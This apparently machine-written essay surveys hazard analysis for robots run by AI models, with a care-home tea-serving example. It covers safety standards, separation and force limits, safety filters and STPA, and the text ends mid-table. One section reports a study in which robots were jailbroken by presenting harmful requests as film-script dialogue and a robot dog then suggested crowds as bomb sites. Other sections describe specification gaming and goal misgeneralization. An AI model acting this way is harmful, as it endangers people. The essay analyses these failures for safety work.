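# Hazard analysis for capable robots that carry out the wrong goal correctly

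## What it means for a robot to carry out the wrong goal correctly

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a machine could hurt someone and what to do about it, ideally before the machine goes into use. For robots, the usual hazards are an arm that swings too hard, a sensor that fails, or a brake that does not hold. A robot run by a large general-purpose AI model can also hurt someone while every part works, by competently pursuing a goal that nobody should have given it or that it learned wrongly in training.

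A nurse in a care home tells a robot to bring a resident a hot drink. In training, the robot learned to put a full cup into a person's hands quickly, and it does this well. It fills a cup with tea at 90 °C, carries it down the corridor without spilling any, finds the resident's hands and lets go when her fingers close. The resident has a tremor and spills the tea in her lap. The robot hit nobody and stayed within every force and speed limit. An engineer who takes it apart afterwards finds nothing broken, and the robot will do the same thing if it gets the same instruction tomorrow.

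In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine care homes of 2036 in which humanoids hand coffee to frail residents. They stress reliability, because a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. But someone who logs only dropped cups and missed grasps would count handing a resident a scalding drink as a success. If the robot routinely serves drinks that hot, making it more reliable would scald more residents.

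### The vocabulary of machine safety

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), supply most of the terms. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so the scald is harm. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the tea. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts, a hazard is instead a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as "a person who cannot hold a cup is holding one full of scalding liquid". The tea is therefore already a hazard in the kitchen under the ISO/IEC definition, but in STPA the hazard begins when the robot lets go of the cup. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a lukewarm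 spill every week may well be a smaller risk than one serious burn in ten years.

ISO/IEC also warn that the public tends to think "safe" means protected from all hazards, when it only means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. If nobody recognized the tea as a hazard, a robot that scalds people could still be called safe in this narrower sense. But the analyst has no excuse for missing this hazard, because the guide tells standard writers to consider vulnerable consumers, including people at greater risk because of age or physical condition, and a tremor is not unusual in a care home.

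*Fault* and *failure* mean different things here, though people use them interchangeably in ordinary speech. *Fault* (2017), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that could lead to an error in a system, such as a cracked solder joint in the gripper's force sensor. A failure is the event in which something stops doing what it has to do, as when the joint comes apart and the sensor reads zero.

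A *safety function* is whatever must happen to prevent a particular hazardous event or reduce its consequences. IEC (2022), in an overview of its general standard IEC 61508, gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. On the care-home robot, it might be a protective stop that halts the arm when somebody steps too close. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on the systems performing these functions responding correctly to their inputs. It includes the protective stop but not a padded elbow, because padding works without responding to any input.

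An *integrity level* limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the machinery standard ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) instead. IEC expresses each SIL as a range of risk reduction factors, which is more than 10 and up to 100 for SIL 1 and rises tenfold with each level, up to 100,000 for SIL 4. In its worked example, a SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 reduces the frequency of an accident that would kill one person from about once every 10 years to about once every 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less deadly. A level applies to a function, not to a whole robot, so if the designers specified no function that concerns hot liquid, no level covers the tea.

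The *operating domain* is the set of tasks, places and conditions for which a system is designed and claimed to be safe, for example "cold drinks, ground floor, daytime". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The robot's safety case might include the argument that no resident will be scalded because the dispenser cannot heat water enough to scald, with test records as evidence.

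*Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, describes functional safety as just one method of dealing with hazards and gives primary importance to removing them by design. For example, a dispenser that cannot reach a scalding temperature removes the hazard of scalding tea, and installing it requires no theory of the robot's goals. But someone has to foresee that hazard first, and a robot that takes open-ended instructions will also encounter bathwater, bleach, kitchen knives and other people's pills.

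### Is a wrong goal a systematic fault?

Safety engineers divide failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from wear and degradation. Engineers can't predict when a given motor bearing will seize, but the failure rate across thousands of bearings is steady enough to use in calculations. Systematic failures come from mistakes, and IEC lists incorrect specifications, software errors, human error and the omission of a needed safety function among the causes. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its definition from IEC 61508, defines the term as a failure related in a deterministic way to a certain cause, which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate. Spare parts do not help. Two controllers with the same bug will go wrong together, so a simple backup does not help either, as the safety consultancy exida notes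 in *Systematic failure*.

According to IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random failures, until growing complexity made them consider systematic failures too. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in which the specification was the primary cause in 44%. Design and implementation accounted for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%, so in about two-thirds of the cases the primary cause arose before the system entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants, petroleum plants and machinery, so the exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for robots. The study does show that classical safety engineering dealt with more than broken parts.

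Electropedia (2015) defines a *systematic fault* as one that appears whenever particular conditions of use are encountered. The tea robot fits this definition fairly well, because its fault appears when it hands a very hot drink to someone whose hands are shaking. New motors would not fix this, and a second copy of the same model, installed to check the first, would probably approve the handover. Someone has to change the design, by retraining the robot or adding a requirement.

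There are at least three places where the fit is poor:

- A fault is an abnormal condition, and the robot's condition is normal. If the specification is silent about tremors, the robot conforms to it, and the fault sits in a document.
- Many AI models draw their outputs partly at random, so the robot might hand over the scalding cup on one occasion in twenty. An engineer can reply that the tendency is fixed even if its expression varies, which seems right, but it stretches "deterministic".
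- Sometimes the specification was complete and the code correct, and the robot learned the wrong thing anyway. One could call training a manufacturing process and the learned goal a manufacturing defect. No engineer can point to the defective part, however, and retraining to remove it may disturb other behavior.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, draw the boundary differently. They assign random and systematic component failures to functional safety, and hazards that arise from the agent's own decisions in an open, partly observed world to behavioral safety. In their account, behavioral safety adds to functional safety, so a robot that needs behavioral safety still needs its interlocks.

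Under these definitions, a wrong goal can count as a systematic fault if one treats the missing requirement or the flawed training as the cause. Engineers cannot predict systematic failures mathematically, so, as exida explain, they rely on a safety lifecycle of procedures meant to prevent them, with more rigor at higher integrity levels. Much of that work assumes that somebody can write down what the system should do and check the system against that description. A description for a pressure valve fits on a page, but it is not clear that anyone can write a complete one for "help the residents".

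### How an instruction becomes motion

A *robot foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that turns instructions and sensor data into robot behavior. The commonest sort is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces robot actions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) writes such a model as a policy

π_θ(A_t | h_t, ℓ, e)

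where A_t is the sequence of the next few actions, h_t the history of observations, joint measurements and past actions, ℓ the instruction, e a description of the robot's body, and θ the parameters set in training. No symbol in the expression stands for a goal. Part of the goal is in ℓ, where anyone can read it, and the rest is spread through θ, which may hold billions of numbers.

Many current systems put a planner above the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model reads the user's instruction, works out the steps and tracks progress, while a separate VLA converts vision and language into motor control. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) generalizes this into three roles. The planner interprets what the user wants, decides what to do next and checks the result. The skills below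 it may be VLAs, navigation routines or perception modules. A low-level controller at the bottom runs continuously, keeping the body stable and enforcing its control limits without waiting for the planner.

In outline, the planner in the tea example takes the instruction "bring her a hot drink" and splits it into finding a cup, filling it, carrying it and handing it over. For the last step, it sends a short command to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLA uses the camera images to produce a stream of positions for the arm and fingers, and the controller turns these into motor commands. Other arrangements are possible, and each holds the goal in a different part of the system.

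| Arrangement | What goes down towards the motors | Where the goal sits |
|---|---|---|
| One VLA, no planner | Arm and hand targets, straight from the instruction | In the instruction and the VLA's parameters |
| Planner that calls skills | Short subtasks such as "hand over the cup" | In the planner's written plan, and again in the parameters of each learned skill |
| Planner that drives the controller itself | Motion targets, through an interface that restricts what the planner may send | In the planner's text and parameters |
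| Planner that writes code | A program that may run several actions before the planner decides again | In the planner's reading of the instruction, then in the program's conditions |

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* distinguishes the three routes shown in the last three rows, and one robot may use all of them within a single task. In every row, the low-level controller has only the next target to reach and no representation of tea.

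When a planner calls skills, the planner and the skill each have a goal, and the two can conflict. The plan may be "hold the cup until she has a firm grip" while the VLA, trained on brisk handovers, lets go at the first touch. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning-action misalignment, and includes under the term a robot that does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. A reviewer who reads only the plans would pass both that robot and the one that lets go too early.

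The split can also leave each part of the robot without information it needs. *Show-Harness* (2026) argues that fitting a model to a particular robot's motor signals reduces its broad knowledge to an opaque mapping from sensing to movement, whereas a planner that stays above the controller keeps its knowledge but does not observe how the body carries out its commands. If that is right, the part of the tea robot with access to the fact that tea at 90 °C scalds may never observe the trembling hand up close, and the part that does observe the hand may have lost that fact.

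Checking the outcome may not reveal that the goal was wrong. In the loop that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes, the planner checks after each step whether the robot accepted the request, whether execution ended, whether the physical effect holds and whether the user's intent is satisfied. When the robot releases the tea, the first three checks pass. For the fourth, the planner can only compare the result with its own interpretation of what the nurse wanted.

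### How a goal goes wrong

The same scald can have at least six different causes.

The planner may *misread the instruction*. The nurse asked for "something hot for her hands", meaning a hot-water bottle, and the robot made tea.

The *specification may also be incomplete*, even if the robot understood it perfectly. People leave out what they take for granted. Sinha and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen and expects it, without saying so, not to mix bleach with ammonia. Likewise, nobody told the tea robot that residents with tremors get a half-full cup with a lid.

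In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Suppose the developers scored each handover by how quickly a sensor in the cup detected a closed hand. A robot that folds the resident's fingers around the cup and leaves would get full marks.

*Goal misgeneralization* can occur even when the objective has no flaw. The developers may have penalized every spill and burn, but used young staff with steady hands as stand-ins for the residents. In training, handing over the cup quickly was always safe, and the robot learned to hand it over quickly rather than safely. The problem first appeared when it served a resident with a tremor.

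A robot with the right goal can still scald someone if it has *false information about the world*. It may aim to serve drinks at a comfortable temperature, but the dispenser reports 50 °C when the water is at 90 °C, or the care record lists the resident's tremor under another resident's name. Any safety engineer would recognize the bad thermometer as a fault, and the database error is a less familiar fault, but neither is a wrong goal.

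Finally, a person may give a *harmful instruction*. Sinha and colleagues describe misuse as a spectrum, from idly testing whether the robot will comply with a mildly unsafe request to using it as a weapon.

The robot that learned to deliver full cups fast might be a case of incomplete specification, gaming or misgeneralization, and an observer in the corridor could not tell which without the training records. The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Adding a line about lidded cups to the planner's instructions helps if that line was missing, but it may do nothing for a VLA that learned its behavior from the people it trained with.

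The word "intent" causes confusion here because it can refer to the people or to the robot. Calling an instruction misread implies that the speaker meant something by it. Specification gaming implies that the designers wanted something other than what they scored. Misuse ranges from careless requests to deliberate ones, and only the deliberate ones imply a person who means harm. An analyst can describe incomplete specification and false information without referring to anyone's intent, for example by writing "hot cup released to a person who cannot hold it" and tracing it to a missing requirement or a bad reading.

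None of the six causes requires the *robot* to intend anything as a person does. Goal misgeneralization comes closest because it attributes a goal to the robot, but "goal" can have a modest, testable meaning, which is that the robot brings about the same outcome when conditions change. If the resident moves her hands and the cup follows them, the robot has the goal of getting the cup into her hands, whether or not it has a mind. Experiments are needed to find out how often current systems pursue wrong goals in this sense. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports generally high harm rates for six frontier models that controlled robots on its benchmark, but a harm rate alone does not show which of the six causes led to the harm.

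### The question, and four answers to it

Engineers developed functional safety for presses, boilers and arms that repeat a programmed path. Such a machine does few things, so a careful person can list most of the ways it might hurt somebody, and it will not find a new way to do so when its usual route is blocked. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) contrasts classical robot safety, which often assumes that engineers can fix constraints such as collision bounds in advance, with robots run by foundation models, whose hazards depend on context. Methods built for machines without goals may not cover these robots.

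One answer is to certify limits on force, speed, energy and reach that hold whatever the robot is trying to do. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) comes close to this view when it suggests that strong guarantees often require separating safety from capability. Advocates of extended hazard analysis would keep existing methods, especially STPA, and treat the robot's goals as one more thing that can go wrong. A third group, with Sinha and colleagues near its center, wants robots and their monitors to judge whether an action is safe for the particular person and situation, because nobody can list all the constraints beforehand. Others would require the developer to argue in a safety case, with evidence, that the robot's goals are acceptable for a stated use and place, and would keep the robot out of the care home until that argument is convincing.

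## The case for certified limits that hold whatever the robot is trying to do

Suppose a separate circuit on the care-home robot stops the arm whenever the hand moves faster than 0.25 m/s near a person. The circuit receives no instructions and stores no plan, so the limit applies without anyone having to find out whether the robot is bringing tea, has misunderstood the nurse, or has been tricked into swinging at a resident's head.

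If a layer below the AI model blocks every command that would break a limit, the limit holds for every goal, including goals nobody has thought of. An assurance about the goal itself would have to be correct for each version of the model, and retraining could invalidate it. A speed limit enforced by a circuit still holds after retraining, as long as the arm, the sensors and the circuit stay the same.

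### Keeping the AI out of the safety function

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Fazl Barez (2026) concludes from experiments that engineers should separate safety from the model's decisions. He and American colleagues manipulated several AI-controlled robots using only text. The robots refused openly malicious commands, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented their requests as dialogue for a film script. A commercial robot dog then picked out crowds as good places for an explosive device. Barez proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails.

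His article is an opinion piece that gives no design for either device and no figures for how often the trick worked. It does show why a model's refusals are a poor foundation for safety, since reframing the prompt was enough to remove them but would have no effect on a brake.

Michael Bearman makes a similar argument from industry in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. He is happy for AI to plan routes and learn from repeated trips, but he wants a separate system, with defined and verifiable logic, to decide whether a 3,000-pound vehicle stops before it reaches a worker. That system has to work even when the navigation model has misread the warehouse. Bearman is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, according to his EHS Today author profile, *Michael Bearman*. Vecna sells autonomous mobile robots, so it benefits if warehouse operators come to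 trust AI-guided vehicles with a separate safety layer. But the idea is much older than his article. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* recounts that roboticists have long put safety layers outside the controller, because a controller that does well on average can still go wrong in rare states.

### From a hazard to a number of failures per hour

Before certifying limits, engineers must decide which ones a machine needs and how reliable each must be. In *Machine Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) describes the usual steps for machinery sold in Europe. The manufacturer defines the limits of the machine and its use, identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, and proposes ways to reduce it. Some of these measures become safety functions in the control system. A few requirements apply to all machines, whatever their job. For example, nothing may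 prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command to stop, and a wirelessly controlled machine must stop automatically if it loses the signal.

ISO 13849 sets the required performance level for each safety function using three factors, which Certifico shows as a branching graph: whether the injury would normally heal or would be irreversible or fatal, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could get out of the way. A robot arm that knocks over a frail resident can do permanent damage, the robot works near residents all day, and few of them could jump clear, so the required level is PL e, the strictest. If only able-bodied staff came near the robot, they might be able to get out of the way, which would lower the required level to PL d.

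Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a manufacturer's guide. The last column multiplies them by 8.76 million hours, the total for 1,000 robots running nonstop for a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year across 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 88 to 876 |
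| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 26 to 88 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 to 26 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 to 9 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 to 0.9 |

At PL d, a single robot running day and night would suffer a dangerous failure of the safety function about once every 114 to 1,140 years. "Dangerous" means that the function can no longer act when someone needs it. A protective stop that halts the arm for no reason has also failed, but safely. A dangerous failure injures someone only if a person needs the function before anybody notices the failure. The figure is an average over many machines. The revised ISO 13849-1 makes this clearer by replacing "probability of dangerous failure per hour" with "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour", according to DGUV, the German social accident insurance body.

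Rachman and colleagues calculate that a care-home humanoid would make 100 mistakes a day, or about four an hour. That rate is far higher than one in a million hours, although the comparison is rough because most of the mistakes would be harmless. The difference is a good reason not to let the stop depend on the model that makes the mistakes.

A performance level (PL) covers the whole chain from sensor to brake. When every part of the chain has to work, engineers add the failure rates. Three parts that each have a dangerous failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would each qualify for PL d, but together they reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) targets PL e components and argues that established methods can evaluate the sensors and the safety controller. It claims no certified level for the complete system because it has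 no validated failure rate for the humanoid's own reaction to a stop command.

The current standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2:2025, gives default levels that designers can depart from after a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on standards committees for robot safety, lists several of them. A protective stop needs PL d, an emergency stop needs PL c, and a function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s needs PL d. Umbreit calls the annex with the defaults informative, which would make it guidance only, but ISO (2025) marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, or part of the requirements, on the standard's contents pages. The revision also creates a class of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, so the requirement for them is usually only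 PL b.

### How far away the robot must stay

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, includes a rule for keeping them apart. The rule uses the protective separation distance, which ISO defines as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 incorporated this material. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the formulas for the distance are now in Annex L, which is normative.

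With the terms that *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists, the distance is

S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, T_r the system's reaction time, T_s the time the robot then needs to stop, and S_s the distance it covers while stopping. C is how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

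*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot travels 0.20 m in the 0.2 s it takes to react, then brakes at 2.0 m/s² and stops after another 0.5 s and 0.25 m. The person covers 1.12 m in those 0.7 s. With allowances of 0.33 m, the required separation is 1.12 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90 m, more than half of which is the distance the person walks.

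*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the rule in reverse to calculate how fast the robot may go at a given distance. With the same figures, the limit is about 0.32 m/s when the person is 1 m away and reaches zero at 0.65 m, so a robot that relied on this rule alone could never hand anyone a cup.

### How hard the robot may touch someone

A second mode, power and force limiting, is meant for work at close quarters and permits contact but caps its severity. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the cap. They report that the 2025 revision adopted the methods for contact unchanged in Annex M, which ISO lists as informative.

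The model reduces a collision to two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and approaches at speed v, the body part has an effective mass m_H and is at rest, and the spring, of stiffness k, represents the tissue. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed, and the kinetic energy lost by then is

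½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is known as the reduced mass. At that moment the lost energy sits in the spring, which stores F²/2k when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two energies equal and putting in the largest permitted force gives the largest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μ k)

For a brief blow to the chest, the usual values are a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective body mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass μ is 400/50 = 8 kg. The permitted speed is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s. The contact energy is 280² / 50,000, or about 1.6 J, and the chest compresses by about 11 mm.

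Zanella and colleagues point out that the limit is the same whether or not the robot bounces off afterwards, because the peak force comes at maximum compression. The robot's goal doesn't affect the limit either, since an arm moving at 0.63 m/s pushes equally hard whether the robot is trying to kill someone or help them.

The permitted speed depends on the circumstances of the blow. If the resident is in an armchair and her chest cannot recoil, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body's mass as infinite, which raises μ to the robot's full 10 kg. ISO/TS 15066 also allows at least twice as much force in a brief blow as in sustained pressure. With the force limit halved to 140 N and no recoil, the permitted speed falls to 0.28 m/s. The limits are based on pain thresholds that researchers in Mainz measured at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Frail residents may well need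 lower limits, which would reduce the permitted speed proportionally.

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. For an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, the estimate is 10 kg. Zanella and colleagues warn that the true effective mass is higher than this in some postures, so the permitted speed is too high. The calculation also ignores the payload's temperature, so it treats a cup of tea as about 0.3 kg whether the tea is hot or cold.

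### Filters that override commands

A speed cap is a crude limit for a robot with many joints moving among people who are also moving. Safety filters apply the same idea to the robot's whole state, meaning its position, speed and whatever else the designers include. The AI model proposes a command, and the filter passes it on, alters it or replaces it.

One common kind uses a *control barrier function*. The designers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter passes a command only if the command satisfies

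dh/dt ≥ −α h

for some positive constant α, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. Let h be the distance the robot has in hand beyond the required separation, and let α be 1 per second. With 0.5 m in hand, the robot may close in at up to 0.5 m/s. With 0.1 m in hand it may do 0.1 m/s, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. As long as the condition holds, h can't shrink faster than an exponential decay, so if it starts positive it never reaches zero.

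*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) bases h on the smallest distance predicted between the person and the robot during the time the robot needs to stop. The classical method assumes that the person keeps approaching at constant speed, while the new version assumes constant acceleration and relies on the margin C to cover jerky movements.

*Reachability analysis* starts from the failures and works backwards. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative if the failure has already happened. The analysis computes

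V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the lowest value ℓ reaches from x onwards

and the filter keeps V at or above zero. A robot 0.2 m from a person who is standing still hasn't touched anyone. But if it is moving at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop, so V is already negative and no command can prevent the collision. The filter has to step in before that point, and until then it can leave the AI alone. The drawback is the computation, which in standard grid methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables and becomes impractical for a whole humanoid.

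Neither h nor V contains a term for the goal.

### FEARL: proving something about a robot run by a foundation model

A filter that checks every command adds computation, and the commands it substitutes may suit the task poorly. Ideally, engineers would prove in advance that the robot's own policy keeps to the limits, but verification tools can handle only small neural networks. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) addresses this with a system called FEARL, which splits the policy in two.

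A large controller, which may be a VLA, takes in the images and the instruction and sends a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small safety module. This module has two layers of 32 units and also receives readings from dedicated safety sensors, such as laser distance measurements. It determines the final action, under rules that refer only to the sensors. In the indoor tests, for example, the robot must not drive forward if a reading straight ahead is below 0.2 m. A computer can check that the rule holds for *every* list of numbers the controller could send, so the certified limit applies even if the controller is hallucinating or has been hijacked.

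A verification tool could check most of the small module's behavior. Before deployment, it marks the regions of the module's inputs where it certifies that the module obeys the rules. The certificate is statistical. In simulation, the target was 99.99% confidence that the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified region. Outside that region, a conventional shield monitors the module and replaces unsafe actions.

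| Test | Inputs certified | Violation rate without → with shield | Success rate without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground, simulated | 99.4% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Indoor, Stretch 2 with custom controller, simulated | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor, Stretch 2 with VLA, simulated | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor, Unitree GO2, simulated | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |
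| Indoor, physical Stretch 2 | 77.1% | 27.8% → 0% | 61.1% → 61.1% |

The Stretch 2 is a wheeled robot with an arm, and the GO2 is a four-legged robot that Corsi and colleagues tested only in simulation. In most rows, enforcing safety reduced performance only slightly. The exception is the VLA, whose success rate fell by about 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only 1.13% of its actions.

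Corsi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule. The bound is the 0.5% multiplied by the certified share of the inputs and by a factor for how unevenly the robot spreads its time over the possible inputs. This factor can be large, because a robot that keeps to a few routes keeps seeing the same few sensor patterns. With the custom indoor controller, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing once the factor passes about 250, so the zero violations in the table are more impressive than the theorem.

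The physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 m. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 15% per run. The improvement from 27.8% is encouraging, but 18 runs are far too few to support an integrity level.

The proof also concerns sensor readings, which can differ from what is in the room. The physical robot reduces its laser scan to 11 narrow beams, 18° apart. At 1 m, the gap between neighboring beams is about 31 cm, wide enough to miss a walking stick. When a beam returns no valid reading, as could happen with a glass door, the software enters the maximum range of 3 m, which the safety module treats as open floor. The usual practice in functional safety is instead to treat a lost signal as a reason to stop.

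### What the guarantee assumes

Someone has to know the unsafe states and define them in quantities that the robot can measure. FEARL leaves out rules such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table, because the robot would first have to recognize the glass. Defenders of certified limits can reply that more limits can be added. A temperature sensor in the gripper could stop the robot from releasing any cup above a set temperature, which would have prevented the scald whatever the robot was trying to do. But as with a dispenser that cannot scald, somebody has to foresee the hazard first. Bearman himself mentions a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018 and put 24 workers in hospital. The robot worked as designed, and the accident happened because the safety system took no account of its load. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive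 Domains* describes a trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement with limited scope, and certified limits are firmly at the strong, narrow end.

The guarantee also needs an adequate model of the robot. The 1.90 m in the earlier example assumes braking at 2.0 m/s². If a wet floor halves that rate, the same formula gives 2.95 m. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* lists heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the things that change these values in operation. In its example, a measured separation of 2.0 m would leave 10 cm to spare on the original figures but is about 0.86 m too short under the actual operating conditions. A barrier function with the wrong braking figure has the same problem, because the robot can still hit someone even though the proof is mathematically correct. Operators can reduce this risk by checking the real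 values against the range the designers validated and slowing the robot down when any value falls outside it.

Finally, the robot must have a safe state it can reach in time. For an arm on a fixed base, standing still is usually safe enough. The revised ISO 10218 series requires a "normal stop" function that should, for instance, halt the robot without making it drop its load. A humanoid, however, can fall when it stops. Its stopping time also depends on its gait and balance controller, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives a separation distance based on the worst measured stopping time and does not call that distance certified. The tea robot has a smaller version of this problem, because the tea keeps running if a protective stop freezes its arm while it is pouring.

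## The case for extending hazard analysis to the robot's goals

Engineers can't decide to fit a temperature sensor to the gripper until someone has identified scalding tea as a hazard. Those who want to extend hazard analysis argue that they already have methods for identifying such hazards, because they have long had to explain accidents in which every part worked. On this view, a wrong goal is one more cause to enter in an existing analysis.

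Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect several such accidents in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In one, a Navy pilot following a test plan aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software did what it was designed to do and fired a live missile from a better position, at an aircraft nobody wanted to attack.

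### Why failure-based methods miss the tea

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. For the tea robot, they might write that a seized motor could make the gripper drop the cup. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident such as "resident scalded" and work backward, through AND and OR gates, to basic events such as "gripper fails" and "dispenser overheats". If they have a probability for each basic event, they can calculate one for the accident.

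None of these events happened on the day of the scald. Analysts could add "robot hands hot tea to someone who cannot hold it" as a basic event, but nothing in the method prompts them to think of it, and they would struggle to find a probability for it. Leveson and Thomas point out that the arithmetic assumes failures follow a statistical pattern, and that software failures and human errors don't. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) applied both methods to a search-and-rescue robot and found failure rates for software modules and human error far harder to obtain than those for hardware, which reliability tests can supply.

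Failure-based methods can capture some hazards in which no part fails. The rescue-robot FMEA has a row for an operator who sends the robot somewhere its obstacle avoidance will not let it go. This can happen when every part is working, if the operator has misjudged the scene, but the analysts had to think of the conflict themselves.

### STPA on a cup of tea

An STPA begins with *losses*, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders cannot accept. Residents, nurses and managers might name injury to a person, damage to property, and a resident going without a drink. If they left out the missed drink, the best robot under the analysis would be one that never served anything.

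The *hazards* come next. Leveson and Thomas require each one to be a state that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment and that nobody ever wants. This rules out "hot tea in the building", just as they rule out "aircraft in flight". Three hazards are enough for the example:

- A person who cannot hold a cup is holding one full of scalding liquid.
- Scalding liquid is outside its container near a person.
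- A resident has had nothing to drink for too long.

None of them mentions the gripper or the AI model, because naming a component this early would narrow the search for causes. Analysts then negate each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "a person who cannot hold a cup must not receive one full of scalding liquid". They also write constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if scalding liquid reaches a person, someone must find out quickly and treat the burn.

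After analysts settle the losses, hazards and constraints, they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of what controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. For the care-home robot, it might contain four controllers, with the cup, the tea and the resident's hands at the bottom.

| Controller | Commands it sends down | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | "Bring her a hot drink" | The robot's report that it has finished |
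| Planner | Subtasks such as "hand over the cup" | The dispenser's temperature reading, the care record, a message when each subtask ends |
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Targets for the arm and fingers, including when to pour and when to let go | Camera images, joint positions, grip force |
| Low-level controller | Motor commands | Joint positions and forces |

The drawing already shows a flaw. The VLA decides when to let go but receives no temperature reading, while the planner receives the temperature but no images of the hands. Leveson and Thomas list several problems that can become obvious at this stage, including controllers that lack the feedback they need to choose safe commands.

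Analysts then go through the commands and ask when each would lead to a hazard. There are four types of *unsafe control action*:

| Type | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
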